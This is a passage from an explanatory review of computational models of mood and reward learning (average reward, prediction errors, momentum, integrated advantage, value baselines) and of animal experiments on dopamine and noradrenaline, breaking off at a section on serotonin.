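- **Average reward:** R̄ ← R̄ + η(r − R̄)
- **Average prediction error:** p ← p + η[(r − V) − p], where V ← V + α(r − V)
- **Momentum:** m ← m + η[(r − v) − m], where v ← v + α(r − v + fm)
- **Integrated advantage:** h ← h + η(A − h), where A = Q(s, a) − V(s)

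The rule for momentum differs from the rule for average prediction error only in the term fm, which adds the recent trend, weighted by f, to the animal's expectations.

Suppose an animal eats from one of two fruit trees every morning, choosing at random. It can see how much fruit is on the other tree. Both trees have long borne 4 fruits a day. A warm spell raises both to 8 and then to 12, and on day 5 a blight cuts one back to 4. The animal happens to pick the healthy tree from then on. The advantage of its choice is the fruit it eats minus the average yield of the two trees. All rates are 0.5 and f is 1.

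| Day | Fruit eaten | Fruit on the other tree | Average reward | Average prediction error | Momentum | Integrated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 11.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | 11.8 | 1 | −1 | 3.5 |

On day 7 the average reward is still rising towards 12, but the average prediction error is fading because 12 fruits are no longer a surprise. Momentum is negative because the animal had extrapolated from the warm spell and by the end of day 5 expected 14 fruits, so 12 was disappointing. The integrated advantage was unaffected by the warm spell, which improved both trees equally, and began to rise only when the choice of tree made a difference.

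Researchers can distinguish the first two records by fitting an equation to people's mood ratings. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* gives past outcomes and past expectations separate weights, both fading with time. The weight on expectations should be zero if mood follows average reward, and equal and opposite to the weight on outcomes if mood follows average prediction error. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar equation with one weight for the expected value E of a gamble and another for the prediction error r − E, where r is the reward. *Mood computational mechanisms underlying increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients* points out that equal weights would cancel the expectation, since wE + w(r − E) = wr. In experiments on reported happiness, both weights were positive and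 the error had the larger one, which places happiness between the two records. But Eldar and colleagues note that being offered an attractive gamble is itself a pleasant surprise, so the weight on expectations may partly reflect another kind of prediction error.

### Average reward as the price of time

Most of the algorithms described so far discount later rewards, which keeps the total finite. Average-reward learning drops the discount. Its goal, as *Tamping Ramping* sets it out, is to maximise the long-run reward per step, and it measures the value of each state relative to that average. The prediction error becomes:

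δ = r − R̄ + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose an animal alternates between walking, which brings a reward of 0, and eating, which brings 2, so its average reward is 1 per step. Once it has learned the pattern, being about to eat is worth 1 more than being about to walk, and the prediction error is zero both when it walks (0 − 1 + 1) and when it eats (2 − 1 − 1). Because the average is subtracted from each reward, a meal counts as a gain only if it brings more than 1, and a step without food counts as a loss of 1.

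Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, used this cost to explain how vigorously animals act. Earlier models let an agent choose what to do but not how fast to do it. Niv and colleagues simulated a rat in a chamber with a lever and a food tray. At each step the rat chose to press the lever, poke its nose into the tray or do something else, such as groom. It also chose how long the action would take, τ. Each action had a fixed cost C<sub>u</sub> and a vigour cost C<sub>v</sub>/τ, so doing something in half the time doubled the vigour cost. Slowness was costly too, because the rat gave up R̄ for every second it was busy. The value of an action was therefore:

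Q(s, a, τ) = expected reward − C<sub>u</sub> − C<sub>v</sub>/τ − R̄τ + expected value of the next state

If the lever pays out after a certain number of presses, only the terms C<sub>v</sub>/τ and R̄τ depend on speed. The best τ is where a small delay saves as much in effort as it loses in time, so C<sub>v</sub>/τ² = R̄ and

τ* = √(C<sub>v</sub> / R̄)

With a vigour cost of 4 and an average reward of 1 per second, the rat should take 2 seconds. If the average reward rises to 4, it should take 1 second. The reward for the particular action doesn't appear in the formula. A hungry rat, for which food is worth more, should therefore do everything faster, including grooming, to get back to the lever sooner. If the lever instead delivers food after a period of time, the calculation is more complicated, but the best speed still rises with average reward.

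Niv and colleagues proposed that the brain represents R̄ by its tonic dopamine, the slow background level, and not by the brief bursts that carry prediction errors. To simulate dopamine depletion, they cut R̄ by 60 per cent and left the rest of the model unchanged. Under the formula, this makes the best time to spend on each action 58 per cent longer. The simulated rats pressed the lever less, especially when each pellet took many presses, as real rats do after dopamine lesions. The model also slows pressing when each pellet takes few presses, but the effect is hidden because the rats spend most of the session eating.

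The model also separates the immediate effects of losing dopamine from the learned ones. In one task, a rat can climb a barrier to get four pellets or walk to another arm of the maze for one. Rats with depleted dopamine come to prefer the single pellet. Niv and colleagues attribute this change to weaker dopamine bursts, which make the difference between the rewards seem smaller as the rat learns. The loss of background dopamine should slow the rat at once without changing what it prefers. On its first trial after depletion, the rat should still climb for the four pellets, but more slowly.

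Averaging the bursts could give the brain its record of average reward. Without discounting or a subtracted average, temporal-difference errors add up over a session to

total error = total reward + V(last state) − V(first state)

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a long session, the average error approaches the average reward. *Safety out of control* concludes that averaging the fluctuations in dopamine might be all the brain needs to do.

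In the fruit example, the average prediction error fell towards zero while average reward stayed high, because the error compared the fruit only with what the animal expected when it began eating. A full temporal-difference account also includes the error when the animal first learns that food is coming. If seeing the tree raises the reward it expects from 0 to 12, and eating then brings exactly 12, the two errors are 12 and 0, which add up to the reward. If mood is an average of dopamine bursts, it could therefore track either average reward or the average prediction error at eating, depending on whether the average includes the burst when the animal sees the tree.

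A simple average of past dopamine bursts also reacts too late. A newly hungry rat should speed up before it has eaten anything, which requires background dopamine to reflect what the rat expects in its new state. Niv and colleagues cite evidence that the brain controls the bursts and the background level partly separately. Their proposal that background dopamine tracks the average rate of reward reverses an earlier one by Daw and colleagues, in which background dopamine tracked the average rate of punishment and serotonin tracked the average rate of reward. Niv and colleagues suggest that the two proposals might be compatible, since frequent punishment can also make slowness a disadvantage.

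Experiments on people have given mixed support for dopamine's role. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?* reports that Beierholm and colleagues found that people responded faster when the average reward was higher, and that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, strengthened this relationship. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the theory with two tasks that required effort and found that dopamine's effect on vigour did not depend on how much reward people gave up by being slow. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* links the vigour of reaching movements to individual prediction errors, which change much faster than an average. The idea that taking longer means giving up other rewards doesn't depend on dopamine. *High monetary reward rates and caloric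 rewards decrease temporal persistence* found that people were less willing to keep waiting when money was coming in quickly, as expected if waiting then meant giving up more.

### What a value baseline does

Subtracting an expected reward has a different purpose when an agent adjusts its policy directly. After taking action a in state s, the agent changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α (r − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

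where π(a|s) is the probability of the action, r stands for all the reward that follows it, and b(s) is the value baseline. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely.

The baseline can be any number that depends only on the state, and it will not change the average update. Its average contribution, apart from the factor −α, is the sum over actions

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

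The first step uses the fact that π times ∇log π equals ∇π, and takes b(s) outside the sum because it is the same for every action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The baseline does affect how much the updates vary. Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and left pays 11 while right pays 10. A single parameter controls the choice, with higher values favouring left, and the direction term is 0.5 after left and −0.5 after right. Leaving out α, the updates are:

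| Baseline | Update after left | Update after right | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −10.5 | 10.75 | −10.25 | 0.25 |

With no baseline, the agent reinforces whatever it has just done, since both rewards are positive. Only the small difference between 5.5 and 5 moves it towards the better option, which may take many trials. A few early choices of right can make the agent favour right for a long time, leaving it few chances to find out that left is better. With a baseline of 10.5, every trial moves it towards left by the same amount. A badly chosen baseline, such as −10.5, makes the updates noisier than they would be with no baseline.

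Removing a good baseline should therefore slow or destabilise learning without changing the agent's goal. Experimenters can check this by training the same agent with and without the baseline. Language-model training often uses the average grade of several answers as its baseline. This average includes the grade of the answer being updated, so it is not quite independent of the action. The effect is harmless because, with n answers, it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/n but keeps its direction. With eight answers, the average update is an eighth smaller.

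Subtracting average reward has a larger effect in the simulated rat. The term R̄τ depends on how long the rat chooses to take, so it isn't a baseline in the sense of the proof. Setting R̄ to zero removes any reason to hurry, and the best time for each action becomes infinite. The average is therefore safe to remove when the agent subtracts the same amount whatever it does, but not when the amount grows with the time each action takes.

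### Mood that changes the size of a reward

A baseline leaves the reward itself alone. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, proposed that mood changes how large a reward seems. In their model:

perceived reward = r × f<sup>m</sup>

δ = perceived reward − V

V ← V + αδ

h ← h + η(δ − h), with m = tanh(h)

The running average h collects recent prediction errors, and the tanh function squeezes it into a mood m between −1 and 1. If f is 1, mood has no effect. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best possible mood and 8.3 in the worst. (Here f multiplies the reward through an exponent, whereas in the momentum rule it scaled an added bonus.)

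Good surprises improve mood, which makes the next reward seem larger and so produces another good surprise. Expectations eventually catch up with the inflated rewards, and then the process reverses. The table shows an agent that expects 8 and then receives exactly 10 on every trial, with f at 1.2 and both learning rates at 0.5.

| Trial | Perceived reward | Expectation afterwards | Mood afterwards |
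|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 10.9 | −0.41 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 9.4 | −0.83 |
| 11 | 8.7 | 8.9 | −0.56 |
| 13 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 0.63 |

By trial 5 the agent expects 11.6, and its mood is already fading because the positive surprises have been getting smaller. The next reward seems like only 11.2, which is less than expected, and by trial 7 the agent's mood is negative. The low mood then makes a reward of 10 seem like less than 9, until the agent's expectation falls so low that the reward seems better than expected again. With these settings the swings never stop, although the reward never changes. They die out if f is below about 1.16. Slower learning about the reward makes lasting swings more likely by lowering this threshold, to about 1.12 if α is 0.1 rather than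 0.5. Eldar and colleagues describe this as a contest between learning, which gets an animal used to its outcomes, and mood, which makes it more sensitive to them. They suggest that strong feedback of this kind could contribute to bipolar disorder.

With this multiplication, a bad mood would shrink losses, turning a loss of 10 into 8.3. *Parameters as Trait Indicators* describes a bad mood as amplifying losses, which would require an exponent with the opposite sign. Eldar and colleagues avoid the problem in their later model by adding a bonus fm to the reward, as in the rule for momentum. The strength of the bias can also differ between good and bad moods. *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood* fits a separate parameter for each, and Eldar and colleagues suspect the bias is stronger in bad moods, because reacting quickly matters more when things are getting worse.

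Although the bias can do much harm, Eldar and colleagues argue that it can also help animals because natural sources of reward often change together. Suppose an animal expects 4 fruits from each of two neighbouring trees and finds 8 on one of them. If its mood and expectations both update at a rate of 0.5, its mood rises by 2. If the other tree also has 8, ordinary learning would raise the animal's expectation of that tree to 6, and the mood bonus raises it to 7, closer to the actual 8. If the trees vary independently and the other one still has 4, the bonus wrongly raises the expectation to 5. The bias therefore helps to the extent that an increase in one food source predicts an increase in others.

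Mood also helps when a single source keeps improving, as fruit does in spring. If the yield rises by 1 a day, an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.5 eventually expects 2 fruits too few each morning, while a learner with the mood bonus expects only 1 too few. If winter is coming, a low mood lowers the animal's expectations in the same way. When the trend stops, though, momentum makes expectations overshoot, as on days 5 to 7 of the fruit example. Eldar and colleagues accept that moods can reflect a trend that isn't there.

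In their account, mood can stay low without such feedback. An agent that learns more slowly from bad surprises than from good ones becomes too optimistic. If it receives 0 or 10 with equal probability, and its learning rates are 0.1 for bad surprises and 0.2 for good ones, its expectation settles around 6.7. It receives only 5 on average, so its average prediction error is about −1.7 for as long as the situation lasts, a problem that average reward alone would not reveal.

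### Mood as a record of good choices

Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, argue that mood should record how good an agent's actions have been compared with its usual behaviour. Their model includes the average-prediction-error theory as an approximation. If an agent's values are accurate, its average prediction error after taking action a in state s is

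E[r + γV(s′) | s, a] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

So a prediction error is the advantage of an action plus luck. Running averages of the two will agree over many trials, but they can differ when the agent learns about an outcome it didn't receive. In the fruit example, the animal ate 12 fruits on both day 4 and day 5, but its integrated advantage rose on day 5 when it saw the other tree's small crop.

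The advantage also depends on how often the agent takes the action. Suppose an agent takes an action worth 4 when the alternative was worth 8. If it takes the poorer action 90 per cent of the time, the value of the state is 4.4 and the advantage is −0.4. If it takes that action only 10 per cent of the time, the value of the state is 7.6 and the advantage is −3.6. Bennett, Davidson and Niv use this property to explain why people tend to feel worse about a bad result when it follows an unusual choice.

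They also suggest a use for this record in learning, based on a standard method that engineers call momentum. In place of following each noisy update separately, the agent keeps a running sum of recent updates and follows that:

u ← βu + A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)

θ ← θ + αu

If β is 0.9 and successive updates agree, the steps grow to ten times their original size. Updates in random directions largely cancel. This momentum describes changes in the agent's policy, whereas the momentum in Eldar and colleagues' theory describes changes in the rewards around the agent.

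The running sum u has as many numbers as the policy has parameters, while the valence of mood is a single number. The agent can use one number for the advantages if it also keeps a fading record of the directions ∇log π for its recent actions and multiplies the two. The product pairs each action with its own advantage, but also with the advantages of other actions. These mismatched pairs average to zero. When the advantage came before the action, this follows from the baseline proof. When it came after, this follows because the agent's advantages average to zero over its own choices. The mismatched pairs still add noise, so the shortcut is worth using only if the benefit of momentum outweighs the effect of that noise.

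Simply adding the mood to the latest reward wouldn't work for such an agent. Its mood before an action doesn't depend on which action it takes, so the added mood acts as a baseline with the opposite sign, like the −10.5 in the earlier table. It would leave the average update unchanged and could make learning noisier.

In *Emotions as Computations*, Emanuel and Eldar (2023) allow for more than one of these records. They connect happiness and sadness with learning to predict outcomes, and frustration and contentment with evaluating one's own actions. On that view, average prediction error and integrated advantage could describe different affective states, and an animal could have both.

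### Does a good run make the next reward count for more?

After a good run, a baseline makes the next reward count for less, while a mood bias makes it count for more. For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 after its average reward has risen from 6 to 8 and its mood from 0 to 0.5, with f again equal to 1.2.

| Situation | How much the reward of 10 counts |
|---|---|
| Before the good run | 10 − 6 = 4 |
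| After it, with average reward as the baseline | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| After it, with mood bias, from a familiar source now expected to pay 8 | 10.95 − 8 = 2.95 |
| After it, with mood bias, from a source still expected to pay 6 | 10.95 − 6 = 4.95 |

After the run, both mechanisms can make a reward from a familiar source count for less than it did before, because Eldar and Niv's model also subtracts an expectation. The mechanisms differ clearly only when the expectation for that particular source hasn't risen. In that case, the baseline reduces the reward from 4 to 2, whereas the mood bias increases it to 4.95.

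The difference matters most for agents that store values and compare them later. Suppose two slot machines both pay 10. An agent learns about the first during a poor period, when its average reward is 6 and its mood is −0.5, and about the second during a rich period, when its average reward is 8 and its mood is 0.5. If it stores each reward minus the current average, it will value the machines at 4 and 2, and later prefer the first. With mood bias, it will value them at 9.1 and 10.95, and prefer the second. For an agent that adjusts its policy directly, as many language-model training programs do, neither mechanism reverses the average update. Multiplying rewards by f<sup>m</sup> in such an agent only makes each step larger or smaller, as a change in learning rate would.

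Eldar and Niv's experiment with people came close to this test. Participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost money on a wheel of fortune, and then played another set. Those who reported unstable moods later preferred the machines they had played in the better mood, as mood bias predicts. But a single win of $7 probably changes a long-run average very little, so the result is weak evidence against a baseline. A better experiment would replace the wheel with a long run of high or low rewards and vary the delay before the new machines appear.

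Varying the delay would also show whether both mechanisms are at work. An agent could combine them:

what the reward counts for = r × f<sup>m</sup> − R̄

If average reward changes slowly and mood changes quickly, a reward of 10 from a new source would count for more early in a rich period and less later. Early on, mood might be 0.5 while the average was still 6, so the reward would count for 4.95. Once the average had reached 8 and mood had returned to neutral, it would count for 2. Blocking the mood bias should abolish the early increase but leave the later reduction, and removing the average-reward baseline should do the reverse. If a new source seemed less attractive from the start of a rich period, that would be evidence against a mood bias. If it still seemed more attractive long after people's mood had returned to normal, something other than mood would have to be the cause.

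## Experiments that record or alter affective signals in animals

Animals can't report their moods as people can, but experimenters can change the signals in their brains one at a time, which is rarely possible in people. Older methods destroy the neurons that supply a chemical, or block its receptors with a drug, and the effects last from hours to a lifetime. With optogenetics, researchers give selected neurons a light-sensitive protein and use a laser to switch them on or off for a fraction of a second. These interventions can change what an animal learns, what it chooses, how hard it works or how much it enjoys a reward, and often change one without the others.

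### From recordings to stimulation

Schultz and colleagues based their theory on recordings from monkeys, in which the activity of many but not all dopamine neurons resembled a prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, put the share at 55 to 80 per cent. The burst after a better-than-expected reward lasts only 100 or 200 milliseconds, according to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. Other laboratories have since found the same pattern in other species, most clearly in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. But a recording can't show whether the burst causes learning or merely accompanies it.

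Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this in rats with a procedure called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar water, and the experimenter then presents the tone together with a light, the rat learns little about the light because it already expects the sugar water and has no prediction error to learn from. To create an artificial error, Steinberg and colleagues used a laser to activate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, with 20 pulses over one second, each time sugar water arrived during the tone-and-light phase. One control group received the same laser pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein that allows the laser to activate the neurons. Another had the protein but received the stimulation between trials.

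When the light later appeared alone, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar port than either control group. The difference was clear on the first test trial but only a trend across all three trials. In a second experiment, water replaced the sugar. The control rats quickly lost interest in the tone, while rats that received stimulation with the water kept going to the port almost as before. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached the port sooner than the controls but no longer spent more time there. Some of the effect therefore lasted, though some may have depended on the stimulation.

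To test whether the stimulation simply made the sugar more attractive, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two equally preferred flavours. The rats' preference did not change. Inhibition experiments also support the theory. Dudhabhate and Costa report that briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons mimics a negative prediction error.

Dopamine also affects kinds of learning that a simple value update does not cover. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which, with and without rewards. The rats came to associate the earlier cues with the particular events that came next, but the cues gained no value of their own. Kutlu (2022) found that new, neutral cues triggered dopamine release in mice and that the response faded as the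 cues became familiar. Animals normally learn more slowly about a cue they have already encountered many times without consequence. Changing the dopamine response while the cues were becoming familiar, before any reward was involved, strengthened or weakened later learning.

Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. Animals trained in this order learn both that the cue signals the absence of reward and that it is associated with that particular reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons in the interval between the reward and the cue abolished both kinds of learning. An agent that stores only one number per cue could not reproduce all of these results.

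### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn backward from rewards. In their model, an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for events that came before it more often than chance would explain. Dopamine marks the current event as one whose cause is worth finding. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, only 10 rewards arrive, and every reward follows a tone. Looking forward, the tone leads to a reward 10 per cent of the time. Looking back, it preceded every reward. The animal can calculate the first figure from the second:

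chance of reward after a tone = share of rewards preceded by a tone × (rewards ÷ tones)
= 1 × (10 ÷ 100) = 0.1

Most earlier experiments could not separate this model from temporal-difference learning, because both reproduce the classic recordings, and blocking too. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests in which the two should differ, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice with a fluorescent sensor. Six of them were:

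| Change in the experiment | Prediction-error model | Backward-learning model | Dopamine or behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar keeps arriving at random times | Response to sugar falls | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| A longer gap precedes a drop of sugar | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay from cue to sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little change | No significant change |
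| Sugar no longer follows the cue | Response to the cue disappears as licking stops | Response persists | Persisted after licking had stopped |
| A second cue sounds before the first cue's sugar arrives | Dip below baseline | Smaller positive response | Smaller positive response |
| A laser suppresses dopamine from the second of two cues until the sugar | No learning | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

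The first result is especially hard to explain with the prediction-error theory. The mice had no experience of laboratory tasks or of the sugar, which arrived every 12 seconds on average. Under that theory, a completely unexpected reward should already produce the largest possible error, so the response should not have grown. The mice also licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were probably not slowly learning how good sugar was.

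Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out every form of temporal-difference learning, because the theory's predictions depend on how the animal divides time into states, which nobody can observe directly. Their results are evidence against the usual assumptions about how animals make that division.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

A different challenge comes from an experiment that changed when stimulation occurred. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, gave thirsty mice sweetened water 1.5 seconds after the start of a tone. The water came whatever the mice did, but over several hundred trials they learned to collect it faster, partly by licking in advance. In the model that Coddington and colleagues fitted to this behaviour, the mouse adjusts its policy directly. The error is the difference between how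 quickly it collected the water and how quickly it could have expected to, and dopamine sets the learning rate:

change in policy = rate set by dopamine × performance error

They then stimulated dopamine neurons for 150 milliseconds as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice received the stimulation only on trials when they had licked before the water arrived, and six only on trials when they had not. If dopamine strengthens whatever the animal has just done, the first group should have come to lick more in advance. Instead, the first group came to lick less and the second group came to lick more.

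A learning rate explains this reversal. A mouse that already licks in advance is close to its best performance, so chance variation mostly makes trials worse than expected. If the error is −0.2, doubling the learning rate doubles the setback to the policy. A mouse that hasn't licked in advance has more room to do better than expected, so a higher rate speeds its improvement.

But the effect depended on the strength of the stimulation. Anticipatory licking increased when Coddington and colleagues stimulated the neurons for half a second at higher power on trials when the mice had licked. In a separate test, mice saw a flash of light followed by stimulation alone. After about 750 pairings, the flash produced a dopamine response in mice that had received stimulation over five times the size of a natural reward response, but not in mice that had received stimulation close to natural size.

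This raises a difficulty for the blocking experiment, because raising the learning rate has no effect when the error is zero. Dopamine in the stimulated rats must have acted more like an added error. Steinberg and colleagues used pulse trains of one to three seconds, far longer than a natural burst, so their results may reflect unnaturally strong dopamine signals. But Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, found that a burst of roughly natural length was enough to reinforce an action in mice. A pulse of natural length can still be too strong, which is why the calibration in the 2023 experiment matters.

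### The dispute since 2024

Defenders of the prediction-error theory have mostly revised it. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) concede that its original form is probably too simple. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation, told The Transmitter (*Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*) that his team had repeated the tests from Jeong and colleagues' 2022 study and could explain most of the data with some version of the theory. Vijay Namboodiri, who led that study, called this a fair point but objected that no single version fits all the results, and that an animal can't switch algorithms from one experiment to the next.

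In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that an odour predicted water, and then received extra water between trials. When the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less after the odour and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another odour announced the extra water, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The backward-learning model had trouble explaining this difference. Looking back from rewards should have weakened the association in both cases, because a smaller share of all rewards followed the first odour. Temporal-difference learning could fit the results if the model included suitable separate states for the time between trials. Unannounced water then makes waiting valuable, so the odour marks less of an improvement. A commentary on the study,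 *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the results reaffirmed the prediction-error theory.

In January 2026, Namboodiri's group replied with an experiment on forgetting, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik et al., 2026). They taught mice that sugar followed each of two tones half the time, then stopped rewarding tone A. One group of mice heard only tone A during this phase. When tone A was rewarded again, they resumed licking within a few trials, so they had not forgotten the association. A second group also heard tone B, still followed by sugar half the time. Of these mice, 40 per cent never relearned tone A, and the rest relearned it as slowly as they had first learned it. On the backward-learning account, mice lose the link between tone A and sugar only when sugar arrives without tone A before it, which happened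 only in the second group.

The experimenters also removed the proposed signal in mice like those in the second group, using a laser to suppress dopamine neurons for five seconds whenever sugar followed tone B. These mice kept the memory of tone A and relearned it quickly, though they drank the sugar normally. Erasure also occurred when the rewarded B trials began only after five daily sessions with tone A alone. This counts against the rival explanation, in which an animal infers a new hidden context when rewards stop and stores its old memories under the previous one, because the mice should have inferred the new context before the B trials began.

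Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Mice that heard a tone and received sugar about once a minute needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in anticipation, while mice that had ten minutes between pairings needed 8.8. Both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training, so the first group's extra pairings did not make it learn sooner. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. In fear conditioning, tripling the time between shocks cut the number of pairings needed to a third. A programmer can set the learning rate of a standard temporal-difference agent to match either group, but nothing in the algorithm explains why the rate should depend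 on the time between rewards in this way.

The dispute was still unresolved in May 2026. Dudhabhate and Costa expected the temporal-difference account to be either greatly improved or abandoned, and listed salience, causal inference and errors about features other than value among the alternatives. The evidence that dopamine at the moment of reward affects learning is much stronger than the evidence about which quantity it represents. A prediction error in a learning program therefore resembles dopamine in its effect on learning, but may not respond to quite the same thing.

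### Wanting without liking

Rats lick their lips and paws after tasting sugar, and gape and shake their heads after bitter quinine. Human infants react in similar ways. *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reports using these reactions to test whether dopamine produces the pleasure of food. A toxin destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the rats' striatum. Such rats no longer eat for themselves and starve unless someone feeds them. They still responded to sugar water placed in their mouths as positively as healthy rats did, which suggests that dopamine does not produce the pleasure. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that had come before illness.

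More dopamine did not increase enjoyment either. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, studied mice with a mutation that raises dopamine to about 170 per cent of normal. These mice left the start of a runway sooner than normal mice and stopped less often on the way to a sweet reward, but their facial reactions to sugar were no more positive. Drugs that act on opioid receptors in a small part of the nucleus accumbens do make those reactions more positive.

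Berridge calls the part of reward that depends on dopamine "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from conscious desire. It makes a reward, or a cue for one, attractive and worth pursuing. "Wanting" can also change without new learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) repeatedly showed rats a lever and then squirted unpleasantly salty water into their mouths, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. Injections then gave them a salt hunger they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, they approached and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. As with outcome devaluation, a stored value alone cannot explain such an immediate change.

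### Working for better food

In a 1991 experiment by John Salamone and colleagues, hungry rats could press a lever five times for a tasty pellet or eat standard chow from the floor. Healthy rats mostly pressed the lever and ate little chow. After a low dose of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, or a loss of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, rats pressed less and ate more chow. They still wanted food and could still eat it. Feeding rats beforehand instead reduced both lever pressing and chow eating.

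Salamone's group also tested rats in the kind of barrier maze that Niv and colleagues discussed, where rats with depleted dopamine come to prefer the smaller, unobstructed meal. In a control condition with no barrier, the depleted rats still preferred the arm with more food, so they could tell the amounts apart and remember where each was. In another, the unobstructed arm was empty, and they climbed the barrier. These results suggest that the depletion reduced how much effort they would make for a larger meal when an easier one was available.

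The effect of dopamine depletion also depends on how much work a reward requires, as it did for Niv and colleagues' simulated rats. In *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Depletions Make Rats More Sensitive to High Ratio Requirements*, Aberman and Salamone (1999) found that depletion made little difference when a pellet took one press but greatly reduced pressing when it took 64. A test with one press per reward could therefore miss the effect completely. So could a test of an artificial agent whose actions all take the same effort, because the agent never has to choose whether to work harder.

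### Noradrenaline and random choice

The adaptive-gain theory of Aston-Jones and Cohen predicts that a lasting rise in noradrenaline makes choices less predictable. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats compete against computer programs. On each trial, the program predicted which of two options the rat would choose, and the rat earned a reward only if the prediction was wrong. The rats used the history of the game to outguess weak programs, but when a program was too good to outguess, they began to choose almost at random and ignored the outcomes of their recent choices.

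In rats, input from the locus coeruleus to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that helps animals use past outcomes, controlled the switch between choices based on history and random choices. Increasing this input made the rats choose randomly even against an opponent they could have beaten by strategy, and reducing it brought back choices based on history. This resembles a drop in inverse temperature, except that the rats also seemed to disregard what they would have concluded from recent outcomes.

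Kane, Vazey and colleagues (2017), in *Increased Locus Coeruleus Tonic Activity Causes Disengagement from a Patch-Foraging Task*, tested the theory in a setting closer to foraging. Rats could keep taking shrinking rewards from one patch or spend time travelling to a fresh one. The researchers raised background activity in the locus coeruleus with a drug that acted on an engineered receptor. The rats then left patches earlier, and a model with noisier decisions explained this better than one with a steady preference for leaving. The rats also responded more slowly and missed more trials, so the manipulation did more than add the decision noise that a lower inverse temperature would produce.

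Reducing noradrenaline has the opposite effect on choice. In *Dual Contributions of Noradrenaline to Behavioural Flexibility and Motivation*, Jahn, Gilardeau and colleagues (2018) gave monkeys clonidine, which lowers noradrenaline in the brain. The monkeys' choices became less variable, but they traded reward against effort as before. They also squeezed a grip with less force, although they were no less willing to do the work.

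More recent work suggests that the timing of noradrenaline matters as much as its level. Breton-Provencher, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Noradrenaline during Learned Behaviour*, recorded one burst before mice acted on a sound and another after they learned the outcome. The first burst helped the mice to act, and the second, when it followed a mistake, made them more accurate on the next trial. A drug that suppresses noradrenaline for an hour would remove both bursts.

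### Serotonin and the speed of learning

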